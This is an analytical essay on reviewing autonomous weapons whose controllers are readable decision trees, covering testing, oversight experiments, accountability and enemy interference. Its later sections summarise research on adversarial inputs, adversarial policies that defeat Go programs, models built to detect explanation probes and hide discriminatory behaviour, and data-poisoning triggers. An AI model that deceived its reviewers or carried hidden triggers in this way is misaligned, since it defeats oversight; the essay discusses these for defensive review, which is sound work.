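A weapon's surroundings can change even when nobody interferes with it, as when the season changes, a force moves to another coast, or fishermen buy faster boats. One network in Ladner and colleagues' report was trained to recognise German road signs and identified 96.5 per cent of them correctly, but it identified only 88.2 per cent of Belgian signs and 81.5 per cent of Chinese signs of the same kinds. Road signs are designed to be recognisable and nobody was trying to fool the network, yet its error rate was about five times as high on Chinese signs as on German ones, which no amount of testing on German signs would have revealed.

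Reading helps more with the controller. A decision tree assigns an action to every input, including inputs that never occurred in training, and a reader can see which action. If the tree's last test of speed is whether it exceeds 20 knots, the same leaf covers a vessel at 21 knots and a faulty reading of 2,000. The reader can judge whether that leaf's action makes sense and ask for another branch if it does not. Engineers can also record how many training examples reached each leaf, much as Crespi and colleagues marked a leaf whose action was effectively random. A reviewer could require the weapon to wait or call for help whenever the controller reaches a leaf with few training examples.

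This works only if the change is visible in the controller's inputs. Suppose that rain reduces the share of civilian objects the classifier correctly dismisses from 98 to 90 per cent. Of the 1,000 objects, 98 civilian ones are now labelled "military", alongside 19 real targets, so about 84 per cent of the "military" labels are wrong. The controller still receives the same label, so it uses the same well-tested leaf and behaves exactly as the reviewer predicted.

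Proofs have a similar limit, but engineers have to write it down. Farooq and Iqbal assume that the drones start at random positions on the grid, and warn that the risks could differ if the drones start in a cluster or near the edge, as a real team launched from one ship might. With a different communication range, the drones would also form different groups. Proofs have an advantage over test records because engineers can put the new starting positions into the model and rerun the check without retraining the drones or rebuilding the trees. This takes hours for a small team, whereas new trials could take months.

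That requires somebody to describe the new conditions. One test in the competition checked how well a classifier copes with slanted handwritten digits, which another network generated. Six tools settled all 72 questions, proving 64 of the properties. The proofs cover only the slants that the second network can produce, not other changes such as smudges, and nobody could list every equivalent of a smudge for a classifier that has to recognise ships at sea. Farooq and Iqbal recommend monitoring a team while it operates as well as verifying it beforehand. Similarly, a reviewer could approve a weapon only for conditions that somebody has tested or modelled, and require commanders to check that those conditions still hold.

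### From behaviour to effects on civilians

A reviewer who has read and verified a guard boat's tree can infer that the boat will not choose to intercept a vessel that has answered the radio, as long as the radio input is correct. With a sound model of how the boat moves, the reviewer can also infer that it will stay inside its area for as many steps as the proof covers. The reviewer can be confident about how the team will behave in situations that engineers have modelled jointly, but much less confident about other situations.

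Harm to civilians requires a longer calculation. The chance p that the boat wrongly attacks a civilian vessel it meets is roughly

p = s × c

where s is the share of civilian vessels that the sensors mistake for hostile ones, and c is the share of those mistaken vessels that also meet the tree's other conditions for an attack. Suppose that s is 2 per cent, and that the tree attacks only vessels that are both fast and silent on the radio, as 5 per cent of civilian vessels in the anchorage are. If the two things are unrelated, p is 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000.

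Sensor errors may well be related to speed and radio silence. The boats that sensors mistake for hostile ones might mostly be small and fast, and small boats often have no working radio. If half of the mistaken vessels are fast and silent, p is 1 per cent, ten times as high, even though the tree is unchanged. The reviewer can read the conditions for an attack in the tree, but needs data from the anchorage to know how often innocent people meet them. Even then, p measures wrongful attacks, not casualties, which depend on the munition and on who is aboard or nearby.

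The tree does make that work much easier, because it shows which sensor errors matter. If no branch leads to an attack on a slow vessel, then mistaking a slow ferry for a warship is harmless, provided that the boat measures speed correctly. Testers can skip slow ferries and concentrate on fast, silent boats. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters with such boats and no wrongful attack would show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for the vessels most at risk. Testers could narrow their tests of a neural network in the same way only if they thought to check whether it attacks slow vessels and proved that it never does.

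## Whether readable controllers help people stay in control

A readable controller helps people most when they have time to study it, before or after a mission. In experiments, readability has done little for people who had to act while studying the system, and some performed worse. The participants priced flats, played computer games or identified aircraft in a survey. None supervised a real weapon, so the results are only a rough guide to what soldiers would do.

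Three people might want to read an autonomous weapon's controller, and the time they have for it differs enormously:

| Person | Rough time to read | What a readable controller could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Commander, who decides whether to use the weapon | Hours or days, but minutes in an emergency | Which situations lead to an attack, and which conditions to set |
| Operator, who may intervene | Seconds or minutes | Why the weapon is acting as it is, and what it will do next |
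| Investigator, who examines an attack afterwards | Weeks or months | Which rule led to the attack, and who approved it |

### Before the mission

A commander has to predict what the weapon will do and notice situations in which it would do the wrong thing. Readable models seem to help with the first task but not necessarily with the second. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a statistical model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats. Some people also saw the model's formula, which in its simpler version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the model's estimates.

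In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the simpler formula were the best at guessing what the model would estimate. But they followed its estimates no more closely than people who saw a more complex model as a black box, even though they would have done better on ordinary flats by following the simpler model.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked how odd the flat was. So in another experiment, with 800 people, they warned some participants about the unusual combination of rooms. Among those who saw the warning, seeing the formula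 no longer made a significant difference.

The disadvantage was also absent when 1,000 people had to write down their own estimates before they saw the model. A commander's staff could likewise list the situations they expect at an anchorage and decide what a guard boat should do in each before looking at the boat's decision tree. If they start with the tree, they may check that they can follow it but forget to ask whether it suits a harbour full of fishing boats without radios.

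The experiments also give a good reason to use readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which flats the model would misprice because they had read its formula and seen that it overvalued extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. A readable model is apparently very useful to people who are looking for its faults and have time to do so. That favours giving the tree to reviewers and technical advisers, who can then give the commander a short list of situations to avoid.

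Reading is also of little use if the inputs mean nothing to the reader. *ReShap* (2026) reports a study in which 50 people worked out by hand what a decision tree would do in the game Ms. Pac-Man. A neural network had turned the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree asked questions about those numbers. One path through it reads, in words:

```
feature 13 is above 0.81
feature 7 is 1.97 or less
feature 11 is 20.08 or less
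-> action 7
```

This path is easy to follow, but it doesn't show whether the agent was running from a ghost or chasing a piece of fruit. The paper lists this as a limitation. In its simulated Moon landing, the same method used inputs such as vertical speed, and the tree read as sensible advice about when to fire the main engine. A commander needs a tree of that kind, with questions such as "Is the other vessel closer than 200 metres?"

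Many claims that a controller is readable are not based on experiments with people. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures computing time and memory instead, because studies with people are expensive. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts a tree's leaves, but acknowledges that only user studies can show whether a smaller tree is easier to understand. A manufacturer who promises commanders an interpretable controller may therefore mean only that it is small.

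### During the mission

An operator has to read the controller as events unfold. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested this in the building game Minecraft, with a machine partner that fetched and made materials. Two small decision trees, each with four leaves, controlled the partner. One inferred what the human was doing, and the other chose the partner's action. The researchers wrote these trees by hand as substitutes for learned ones.

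In one study, 48 people watched the game for about ten minutes at a time and answered questions every two minutes. They understood the partner's decisions better when the screen showed either the trees or a short phrase about what the partner was doing. Only the trees made them significantly better at predicting what the partner would do next.

In another study, 30 people had to build a house of 89 parts with the partner as quickly as they could. The results depended on how good they were at the game:

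| | Short phrase on screen | Decision tree on screen |
|---|---|---|
| 13 novices | Faster than with no explanation | No benefit, and slower than with the phrase |
| 17 experts | Slower with explanations than without | Slower with explanations than without |

Paleja and colleagues think the experts could already roughly predict what the partner would do, so the display mostly distracted them. Experts also finished sooner when the screen showed one tree instead of two. The groups were small, and the researchers divided people into novices and experts after seeing how fast they built the house alone. Even the novices had played for at least 20 hours. A trained weapons operator would presumably be more like the experts, which fits Wood's expectation that explanations help little in the field.

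The participants rated the partner as more intelligent when they could see its trees, although it ran the same program every time. In the version with one tree, they also trusted it more. This is rather worrying in a weapon, because the operator's trust could rise without any improvement in the weapon or in the operator's performance.

An operator who only supervises may still benefit. Someone monitoring guard boats is more like the people who watched the game than the people who were busy building, and the trees helped the watchers make predictions. But the researchers paused the game to ask their questions, and the watchers never had to decide whether to intervene.

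In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a cooking game with a machine partner, in five groups of ten. One group studied the partner's decision tree after each round, which should be easier than reading it during play. Another group played with the same partner but never saw the tree. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve scores, even though the trees had only two or three leaves.

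A third group could edit the tree between rounds. In the more complicated of the two kitchens, these players improved with practice and did better than those who could only view it. People who played with a neural network scored higher than every tree group in the simpler kitchen, and higher than every tree group except the editors in the other. But the network also played better than the tree in simulated games, scoring 403 against 315 in one kitchen and 295 against 171 in the other, so the comparison is weak evidence about readability. The editors' results suggest that people using a weapon would gain more from being able to change a rule than from seeing it. But each change would produce a new version of the controller, which may need another legal review.

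People can also work well with a readable controller without reading it. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people played the same cooking game with three versions of a policy tree. They scored highest with the version that predicted their next move and used the prediction to choose its own. This result is about teamwork, so it doesn't show whether readable controllers help people stay in control.

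#### Trusting the machine too much or too little

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance on AI, which is accepting its wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting its correct advice. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output.

There is little public evidence about soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

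In the easier rounds with AI advice, that advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and members of the public in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the figures are about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers taking a survey for a little course credit, not making decisions in combat.

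Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 or 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates the problem, because the figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. The total number of trials is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The researchers warn that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

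The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Nobody in this experiment saw how the AI worked, so the result supports Wood's view that trained people can make sensible use of a test record alone. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people over-rely more on a system that is always highly accurate than on one whose accuracy varies. A supervisor who has watched a weapon make the right choice 500 times may therefore pay little attention to its next choice.

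#### Too many machines and too little time

As military work speeds up, people have less and less time for reading. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American targeting system called Maven let 20 people match a cell that needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Maven supports human decisions and is not an autonomous weapon, but the time pressure is similar. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington on 16 September.

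Checking a controller's decisions is harder when one operator supervises several machines. Suppose the operator needs two seconds to check each answer in a tree four questions deep. One boat takes 8 seconds, three boats take 24, and a swarm of 25 takes more than three minutes, by which time the first answers are out of date. Software can highlight the current path through each tree, as the Minecraft display did, but the operator still has to look at 25 trees.

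Research on supervising many machines therefore tends to move people away from the individual controllers. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people steered 25 simulated agents through a single helper that herded them like a sheepdog. This improved performance and reduced the users' workload, but it may have given users too few options in unusual cases, such as when the swarm broke up. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers felt less pressure while plans ran without them and more when a plan failed and they had to step in, which is when an operator would most need to understand the controllers.

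People may also misjudge how much they can handle. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators believed they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with software that advised them what to do next, and 6.83 without it. These estimates reflect the operators' confidence, so a commander who relied on them might assign too many drones.

A more promising use of a readable controller is to let software read it for the operator. If a guard boat intercepts any silent vessel within 200 metres, a program can easily work out from the tree that a silent vessel at 250 metres will be intercepted if it comes within 200, and display "Boat 2 will intercept unless the vessel answers". The novices in Minecraft did best with a short phrase, and a short warning helped people notice the strange flats. Engineers could try to produce such warnings for a neural network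 too, but they would have to run the network on guesses about what happens next, and the reason given in the warning might be wrong.

### What control requires besides reading

The UN group's report speaks of "control and human judgment", and it is tempting to infer that people who can read a weapon's rules are in control of it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

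- causal power, the ability to change what the system does
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation, the system and the effects of intervening
- self-control, which includes being able to pay attention and decide for oneself
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to do the job properly

Readability contributes to only part of epistemic access. Suppose an operator knows a guard boat's tree by heart and sees that the boat is about to intercept a silent vessel. The tree does not show whether the vessel is carrying explosives or is a fishing boat with a broken radio. The operator needs a camera or a nearby patrol to find that out. If the guard boat covers the last 200 metres at 10 metres a second, the operator has 20 seconds to identify the vessel, get permission if the rules require it, and send a stop command over a link that may not be working.

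The controller's design can affect some of these things, whether or not anyone can read it:

| What the operator needs | What reading the controller adds | What the controller's design can add |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scene | Shows which facts matter to the decision | A second look, or a request for help, before an attack |
| Time | Nothing, since reading uses time up | A warning and a fixed wait before an attack |
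| Authority to intervene | Nothing | Very little, since commanders grant it |
| A way to stop the weapon | Shows that a stop command overrides every other rule | A rule that obeys the command, and a safe action if the link fails |

Engineers can also build the wait and the stop rule around a neural network. With a decision tree, a reviewer can confirm that the controller checks for a stop command before anything else, but only a test on the water can show that the radio receives the command and the engine stops.

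Attention and motivation depend mostly on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that supervisors are more likely to want to do their work well if they find it satisfying. Someone who watches three idle boats for eight hours will probably not study the boats' trees. Limits on where and how long the boats operate would help the supervisor more than readable trees would, because there would be less to watch.

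### After an unlawful attack

Unlike the operator, an investigator has time to read the controller's decision tree. Suppose a guard boat sinks a fishing boat whose radio was broken. The log shows that the guard boat was inside its area, that the other vessel was 180 metres away, and that it had not answered. The tree gives "intercept" for those inputs, so the controller worked as written and the rule was at fault.

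The investigator can then ask who approved the rule. The review file may show who chose 200 metres, whether anyone mentioned broken radios, and which official accepted the risk. With a neural network, the file would contain test results, and officials could truthfully say that nobody had approved a rule about silent boats. Salmanowitz hoped that explainable weapons would let investigators trace such failures to whoever decided to delegate the task. With a readable rule, investigators can trace them further back, to the people who wrote and reviewed it.

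A readable controller helps only if somebody keeps the records. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls on states to document the decisions of operators, commanders and legal advisers throughout a system's life, in a form that independent reviewers can use. After a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, an article in Just Security noted that it was not yet clear how far AI had contributed. Even with a readable controller, investigators could not answer that question unless they could establish which software had played a part.

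#### Blaming the operator

A readable rule can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. After a death, a manufacturer might argue that the operator is at fault because the rule was on the screen and the operator could have read it and pressed "stop". This is unfair if the operator had only four seconds, but it could sound convincing to a court that has had months to study the rule.

People may even accept such blame themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI system offered some of them all six actions, and others four, two or only one. They could also reject every action offered.

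In the last emergency, the drone crashed whichever action people chose. People who had only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than people who had two or more. Whether they had two, four or six actions made no significant difference, so having any choice at all was apparently enough to make people feel more responsible.

Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which look like control but give the person no real power over the outcome. The option to reject everything was probably a pseudo-choice, since it could not resolve the emergency. People used it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. A stop button on a weapon would also be a pseudo-choice if the operator never had time to press it.

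People can also blame the machine. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that explanations produced after a decision may conflict with how the public understands an AI system's agency and blameworthiness. It also cites the opposite view, that explainable systems let people trace responsibility to designers and users. Participants in the drone experiment treated the AI as partly responsible, and Faas and colleagues object that most philosophers reserve moral responsibility for humans. A decision tree may encourage this mistake less than a fluent first-person explanation, because it is visibly a list of rules that people chose to install.

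Investigators can protect operators by logging not only the controller's inputs but also what was on the operator's screen, when each warning appeared, whether the link was working and what the operator had authority to do. If the log shows that the warning came four seconds before the attack, investigators should focus on the officials who had months to read the rule before approving it.

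## What happens when an enemy interferes

Engineers can find and repair weaknesses more easily in a readable controller, but an enemy who captures one can find them more easily too. An enemy can also make the sensors give the controller false inputs, and reading the controller does not prevent that. International law probably requires a legal review to consider any interference the state can foresee.

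Enemy interference makes test results a less reliable guide to how a weapon will perform. Suppose a guard boat makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 encounters that happen by chance. If an enemy works out what causes the mistake and can create those conditions in 1 per cent of encounters, the boat will make the mistake about 100 times as often. The rate rises even though the tests were accurate and the software is the same, because the enemy now chooses some of the situations.

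### Inputs altered to mislead

In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled "rifle" with about 90 per cent certainty, even when they rotated it. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, uses the turtle to explain why such mistakes are hard to anticipate. A model might cope with a heavy snowstorm but fail because of a bumper sticker. An enemy may be able to cause such a failure without access to the weapon, by altering something in the weapon's surroundings. A readable controller does not protect against this, because it acts on whatever label it receives.

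An enemy can also disturb simpler measurements, such as distance and speed. A decision tree compares each measurement with a threshold, so small errors matter only near a threshold. If a guard boat intercepts silent vessels closer than 200 metres, an error of 10 metres could change what it does about a vessel at 205 metres, but not about one at 300. Researchers call a model f robust on an input x if

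f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than ε

where ε is the largest change they want the model to withstand.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how much an input must change before a decision tree gives a wrong answer, in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. Their single trees were four or five questions deep, so a person could read them. They also trained a second set to be robust. Ordinary training chooses the question that best separates the examples as they are, whereas robust training assumes that someone may shift each example by up to ε. In an illustration with ten examples, the best ordinary question sorts eight correctly, but an attacker can make it get all ten wrong by shifting the examples slightly. Another question sorts only seven correctly but still gets seven right after any shift of that size.

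The table gives the average change needed to fool each tree, with every measurement scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Change needed, ordinary tree | Change needed, robust tree | Accuracy, ordinary tree | Accuracy, robust tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.17 | 0.46 | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.06 | 0.20 | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| Ionosphere | 0.10 | 0.36 | 92.9% | 98.6% |

Robust training roughly tripled the size of the change an attacker needed to make. It reduced accuracy only on the diabetes data. However, the test sets had at most 154 cases, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

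How vulnerable decision trees are depends heavily on the data. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, tested groups of trees with combined outputs. Such groups are usually too large for a person to read. On fraud data, an ordinary random forest was right 77 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of the time when an attacker could make tiny changes to its inputs. A forest trained for robustness was right 77 per cent of the time without an attack and 76 per cent with one. On another dataset, the ordinary forest lost only one percentage point. Gerlach and colleagues had chosen the size of the changes so that an ordinary forest would lose about a tenth of its accuracy. The measured losses were very different from that, so even forests trained on the same data can apparently differ greatly in how easy they are to fool.

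Their results also give some reasons to prefer small trees. On the larger and more complex datasets, smaller changes were enough to fool forests with deeper trees. Verification time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees in a forest.

These measurements cover only small changes to numbers. With a yes-or-no question such as "Has it answered the radio?", one false answer makes the boat follow the wrong branch. Someone who reads the tree can list all such questions and assess how hard it would be to fake each answer.

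### Opponents who learn

An enemy can also exploit a controller without falsifying any of its inputs, by learning how it behaves. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a controller's exploitability is the difference between the result that perfect play would guarantee and the controller's result against its worst possible opponent:

exploitability(π) = v − min u(π, o)

Here v is the result of perfect play, u(π, o) is the average result of controller π against opponent o, and the minimum is over all opponents. For example, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against a random opponent but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, that player's exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

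Even extremely strong controllers can be exploited. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. These programs played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat them, but they won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo by leading it into positions that it misjudged.

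An earlier opponent had used a different trick to make KataGo end the game too soon when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, then trained a new opponent against the repaired program, which found the second weakness. A short, readable safety rule around a neural network may likewise fix one fault while leaving others that nobody has discovered.

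Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three broader defences. Each worked well against the old attack and much less well once they had trained new opponents:

| Defence | Against the old attack | Against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | Lost no games | Lost up to 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent | Lost up to 90% |
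| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% | Lost 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new opponent won 81 per cent of games against the program trained in nine rounds, but only 4 per cent when the program searched eight times as much before each move. Another still won 42 per cent of games against a much longer search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a known attack is easy to stop, unlike an opponent who adapts.

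Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo's software would stay the same while its opponents learned. A controller frozen for legal review also stays the same, which makes it easier for an enemy to study. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while its opponents are learning, but a weapon that did this would soon have a controller that nobody had reviewed.

Testers could train opponents against a weapon's controller before approval, but the controller would not be proven safe if they all failed, since a better opponent might succeed. If the controller is a small decision tree and engineers have a good model of the weapon's surroundings, they may be able to calculate the worst case instead, as verification software did when it found the losing position in Bastani and colleagues' toy version of Pong.

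Teams are also vulnerable because their members depend on one another. In a cooperative game described in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a policy scored 240 with the partner it had trained with, but 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The researchers used a training method that prevents sabotage, because an ordinary adversarial partner could refuse to collect coins and bring the score down to zero without revealing a weakness in the policy. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that even without a hostile partner, a team may fail much more often if one member acts at random. A single hacked or damaged guard boat could therefore disrupt the others, so testers should try the team with one boat missing or misbehaving.

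This work on games and teams concerns neural networks, and it doesn't show whether a team of small trees would be easier or harder to exploit. Reviewers could ask for the same tests on networks and trees. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that automatically searches for situations where an agent does badly. It doesn't require training a new opponent and works however the agent is built.

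### Explanations made to deceive

The previous attacks make a controller do the wrong thing. Someone could also hide what a controller does from the people who have to approve it. This might be a seller who wants a contract or an intruder who has broken into the developer's systems.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a model can be built to deceive two popular methods of post hoc explanation. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to a decision by repeatedly altering the inputs and observing how the model's output changes. The altered cases often look artificial, so a model can be designed to detect them and give harmless-looking outputs only for those cases. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way with diesel cars that ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test.

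Slack and colleagues tried this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. On real cases, the models decided purely by race or, for the loans, by gender. They reported that LIME and SHAP nevertheless failed to identify race or gender as important. The experiment assumed that a regulator could query the model but not look inside it. A weapons reviewer would be in the same position if a seller refused to hand over the controller. Researchers were still working on defences against this attack six years later, in *SHLIME* (2025).

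A decision tree that controls the weapon avoids the problem because it has no separate explanation to falsify. If the tree used a forbidden input, it would contain a question about that input. Reviewers still have to check that the weapon runs the tree in the file and that the tree is small enough for them to notice an odd question.

An attacker can also plant hidden triggers by tampering with training data. The Asser Institute says a trigger can be anything from an arrangement of pixels to a person wearing sunglasses, and that users notice nothing until the system encounters it. A careful reader would probably spot a trigger in a tree with 16 leaves, because it would need its own question, but nobody could read one in the sensing part. Kwik warns that developers sometimes use public data without checking its source, or pay outsiders to label it, and that even the Pentagon has used gig workers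 for labelling.

An accurate explanation of a controller's decision can also contain false information about the world. Suppose an enemy jams the radio in an anchorage, and a guard boat attacks a fishing boat after failing to receive its reply. An operator who reads the tree will correctly understand that the guard boat attacked because the vessel was within 200 metres and had no recorded reply, but will wrongly believe that the fishing boat never answered. The guard boat's log will contain the same mistake, so investigators will need evidence from another source, such as a recording from shore.

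### When the enemy has the controller

If an enemy captures a guard boat and finds the short decision tree inside, anyone who reads it can see within a minute that the boat leaves alone every vessel that has answered the radio. A neural network could have the same weakness, but the enemy would have to discover it by experiment.

This is a disadvantage, but secrecy is a weak defence for either type of controller. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network but could not see the numbers inside it. The programs they trained to beat it also won games against other Go programs that they had never trained against, and human experts then learned to use the same trick without a computer. Decision trees can also be attacked without being read. Chen and colleagues used one attack that relied only on a model's outputs. Against their single trees, it found input changes that were on average at most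 about 15 per cent larger than the smallest that would fool the tree. An enemy that captured a boat could run either type of controller as often as it liked.

Reading a controller is still much faster than probing it. KataGo's training took more than 15,000 days of graphics processor time, so even a few per cent of that is a lot of computing. A guard boat's controller would probably take much less because it has far fewer inputs. Secrecy would give the boat's owners some extra time, which could be valuable in a war where both sides change their software within days.

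Cryptographers dealt with this problem long ago. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In a controller, random choice can do the job of a key. Suppose one boat has to guard two channels, and an intruder will use one of them. If the boat follows a fixed rule that the intruder has read, the intruder always gets through. If it guards the first channel with probability p and the second otherwise, its chance of meeting the intruder is at least

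min(p, 1 − p)

This is highest when p is one half, so the boat meets the intruder half the time even if the intruder knows the rule.

*Algorithmic fog of war* warns that such randomness makes a system less predictable. But a reviewer doesn't need to know which channel the boat will choose if guarding either is lawful. The reviewer can check each option on the list. Random choice would be far harder to accept if it decided whether to attack. Investigators would need a record of every random choice to reconstruct what the boat had done.

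A state can hide a controller from its enemies and still show it to its own reviewers, who usually work in secret. Buchan notes that this secrecy makes outsiders doubt whether states review weapons rigorously. Publishing the controller would ease some of those doubts but also reveal it to enemies. Showing it to a few independent experts with security clearance seems a better compromise.

### Must a review consider countermeasures?

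A state should expect an enemy to try to fool its weapons, because armies have always tried to deceive each other. According to Kwik, countermeasures are generally lawful ruses of war, although the law forbids some methods, such as using human shields. Reviewers do not have to foresee every possible misuse of a weapon, but a state could not convincingly argue that enemy deception is a kind of misuse they can ignore.

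Kwik also points out that countermeasures do not reduce an attacker's duties to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to take precautions. A reviewer should therefore ask whether commanders could still carry out those duties if the enemy used countermeasures the state can foresee. Buchan's requirement that experts show a system to be secure, as well as explainable and predictable, supports this conclusion.

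The law is less clear about who is responsible when a countermeasure causes harm. Kwik, in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, observes that many states and commentators want AI systems to resist countermeasures, but few have examined how particular rules of IHL apply to countermeasures. A hacker who takes over a weapon and fires it is carrying out an attack and has all the duties of an attacker. It is harder to say who the attacker is when an enemy uses a pattern near a busy market that makes a weapon mistake handbags for rifles. Kwik worries that each side could call the other the attacker, leaving nobody responsible for the deaths.

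According to Kwik, a countermeasure may count as an attack if the person who used it could foresee that it would harm civilians. The main duty to take precautions may then pass to that person. Under this test, a soldier who wears a patterned shirt to avoid detection would presumably not be attacking anyone, but someone who deliberately redirected fire towards the market would be.

The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* discusses the related case of a state that deflects an incoming weapon without aiming it at anything else. It may be difficult to call this an attack, so the state that fired the weapon would remain the attacker. In many cases between simple deflection and deliberate redirection, it would be hard to tell who the attacker was.

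An enemy who has read the tree of a readable controller can more easily foresee what a false input will make the boat do, which strengthens the case under this test for holding the enemy responsible. But the state that owns the boat could have foreseen it too, and would struggle to claim that the trick surprised it. Even if responsibility passes to the enemy, civilians will still have been hurt, so reviewers should not treat the rule as a reason to approve a weapon that is easy to fool.

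#### Conditions to record

No reviewer can list every trick an enemy might invent. The reviewer can record which ones the tests covered, what the tests assumed the enemy knew, and what commanders should do when those assumptions fail. For the guard boats, the approval might include the following:

| What the review found | Possible condition of use |
|---|---|
| An enemy could easily fake the radio input | A second source, such as a camera, must confirm the threat before an attack |
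| The controller withstands distance errors of up to 10 metres | Do not activate the boats where jamming could cause larger errors |
| One misbehaving boat disrupts the other two | Call off all three if one stops responding or acts strangely |
| A captured tree would reveal a weakness | Suspend use after a capture until engineers have changed the tree and reviewers have checked it |
| Testers tried only the tricks known at the time | Report suspected deception at once, and repeat the tests by a fixed date |

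Some of these conditions would be useful for a neural network too, but they are easier to write for a tree because the reviewer can see which inputs can lead to an attack and so need a second source.

The approval should also state when a new enemy trick requires another review. The US Army rules that McKee and Colclough describe for the Lieber Institute apply when soldiers modify a weapon, but a new trick can change the weapon's effects even if no one has modified it. The Pentagon's senior review covers changes in expected countermeasures, but the guard boats would probably be exempt from it.

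A commander who suspects such a trick must quickly decide whether to keep using the weapon. If the trick involves a measurement the controller uses, an adviser can trace it through the tree and say which situations to avoid until engineers fix the problem. If the trick fools the sensing part, reading the tree will not show how often that happens, and the commander may have to withdraw the boats until someone retests them.
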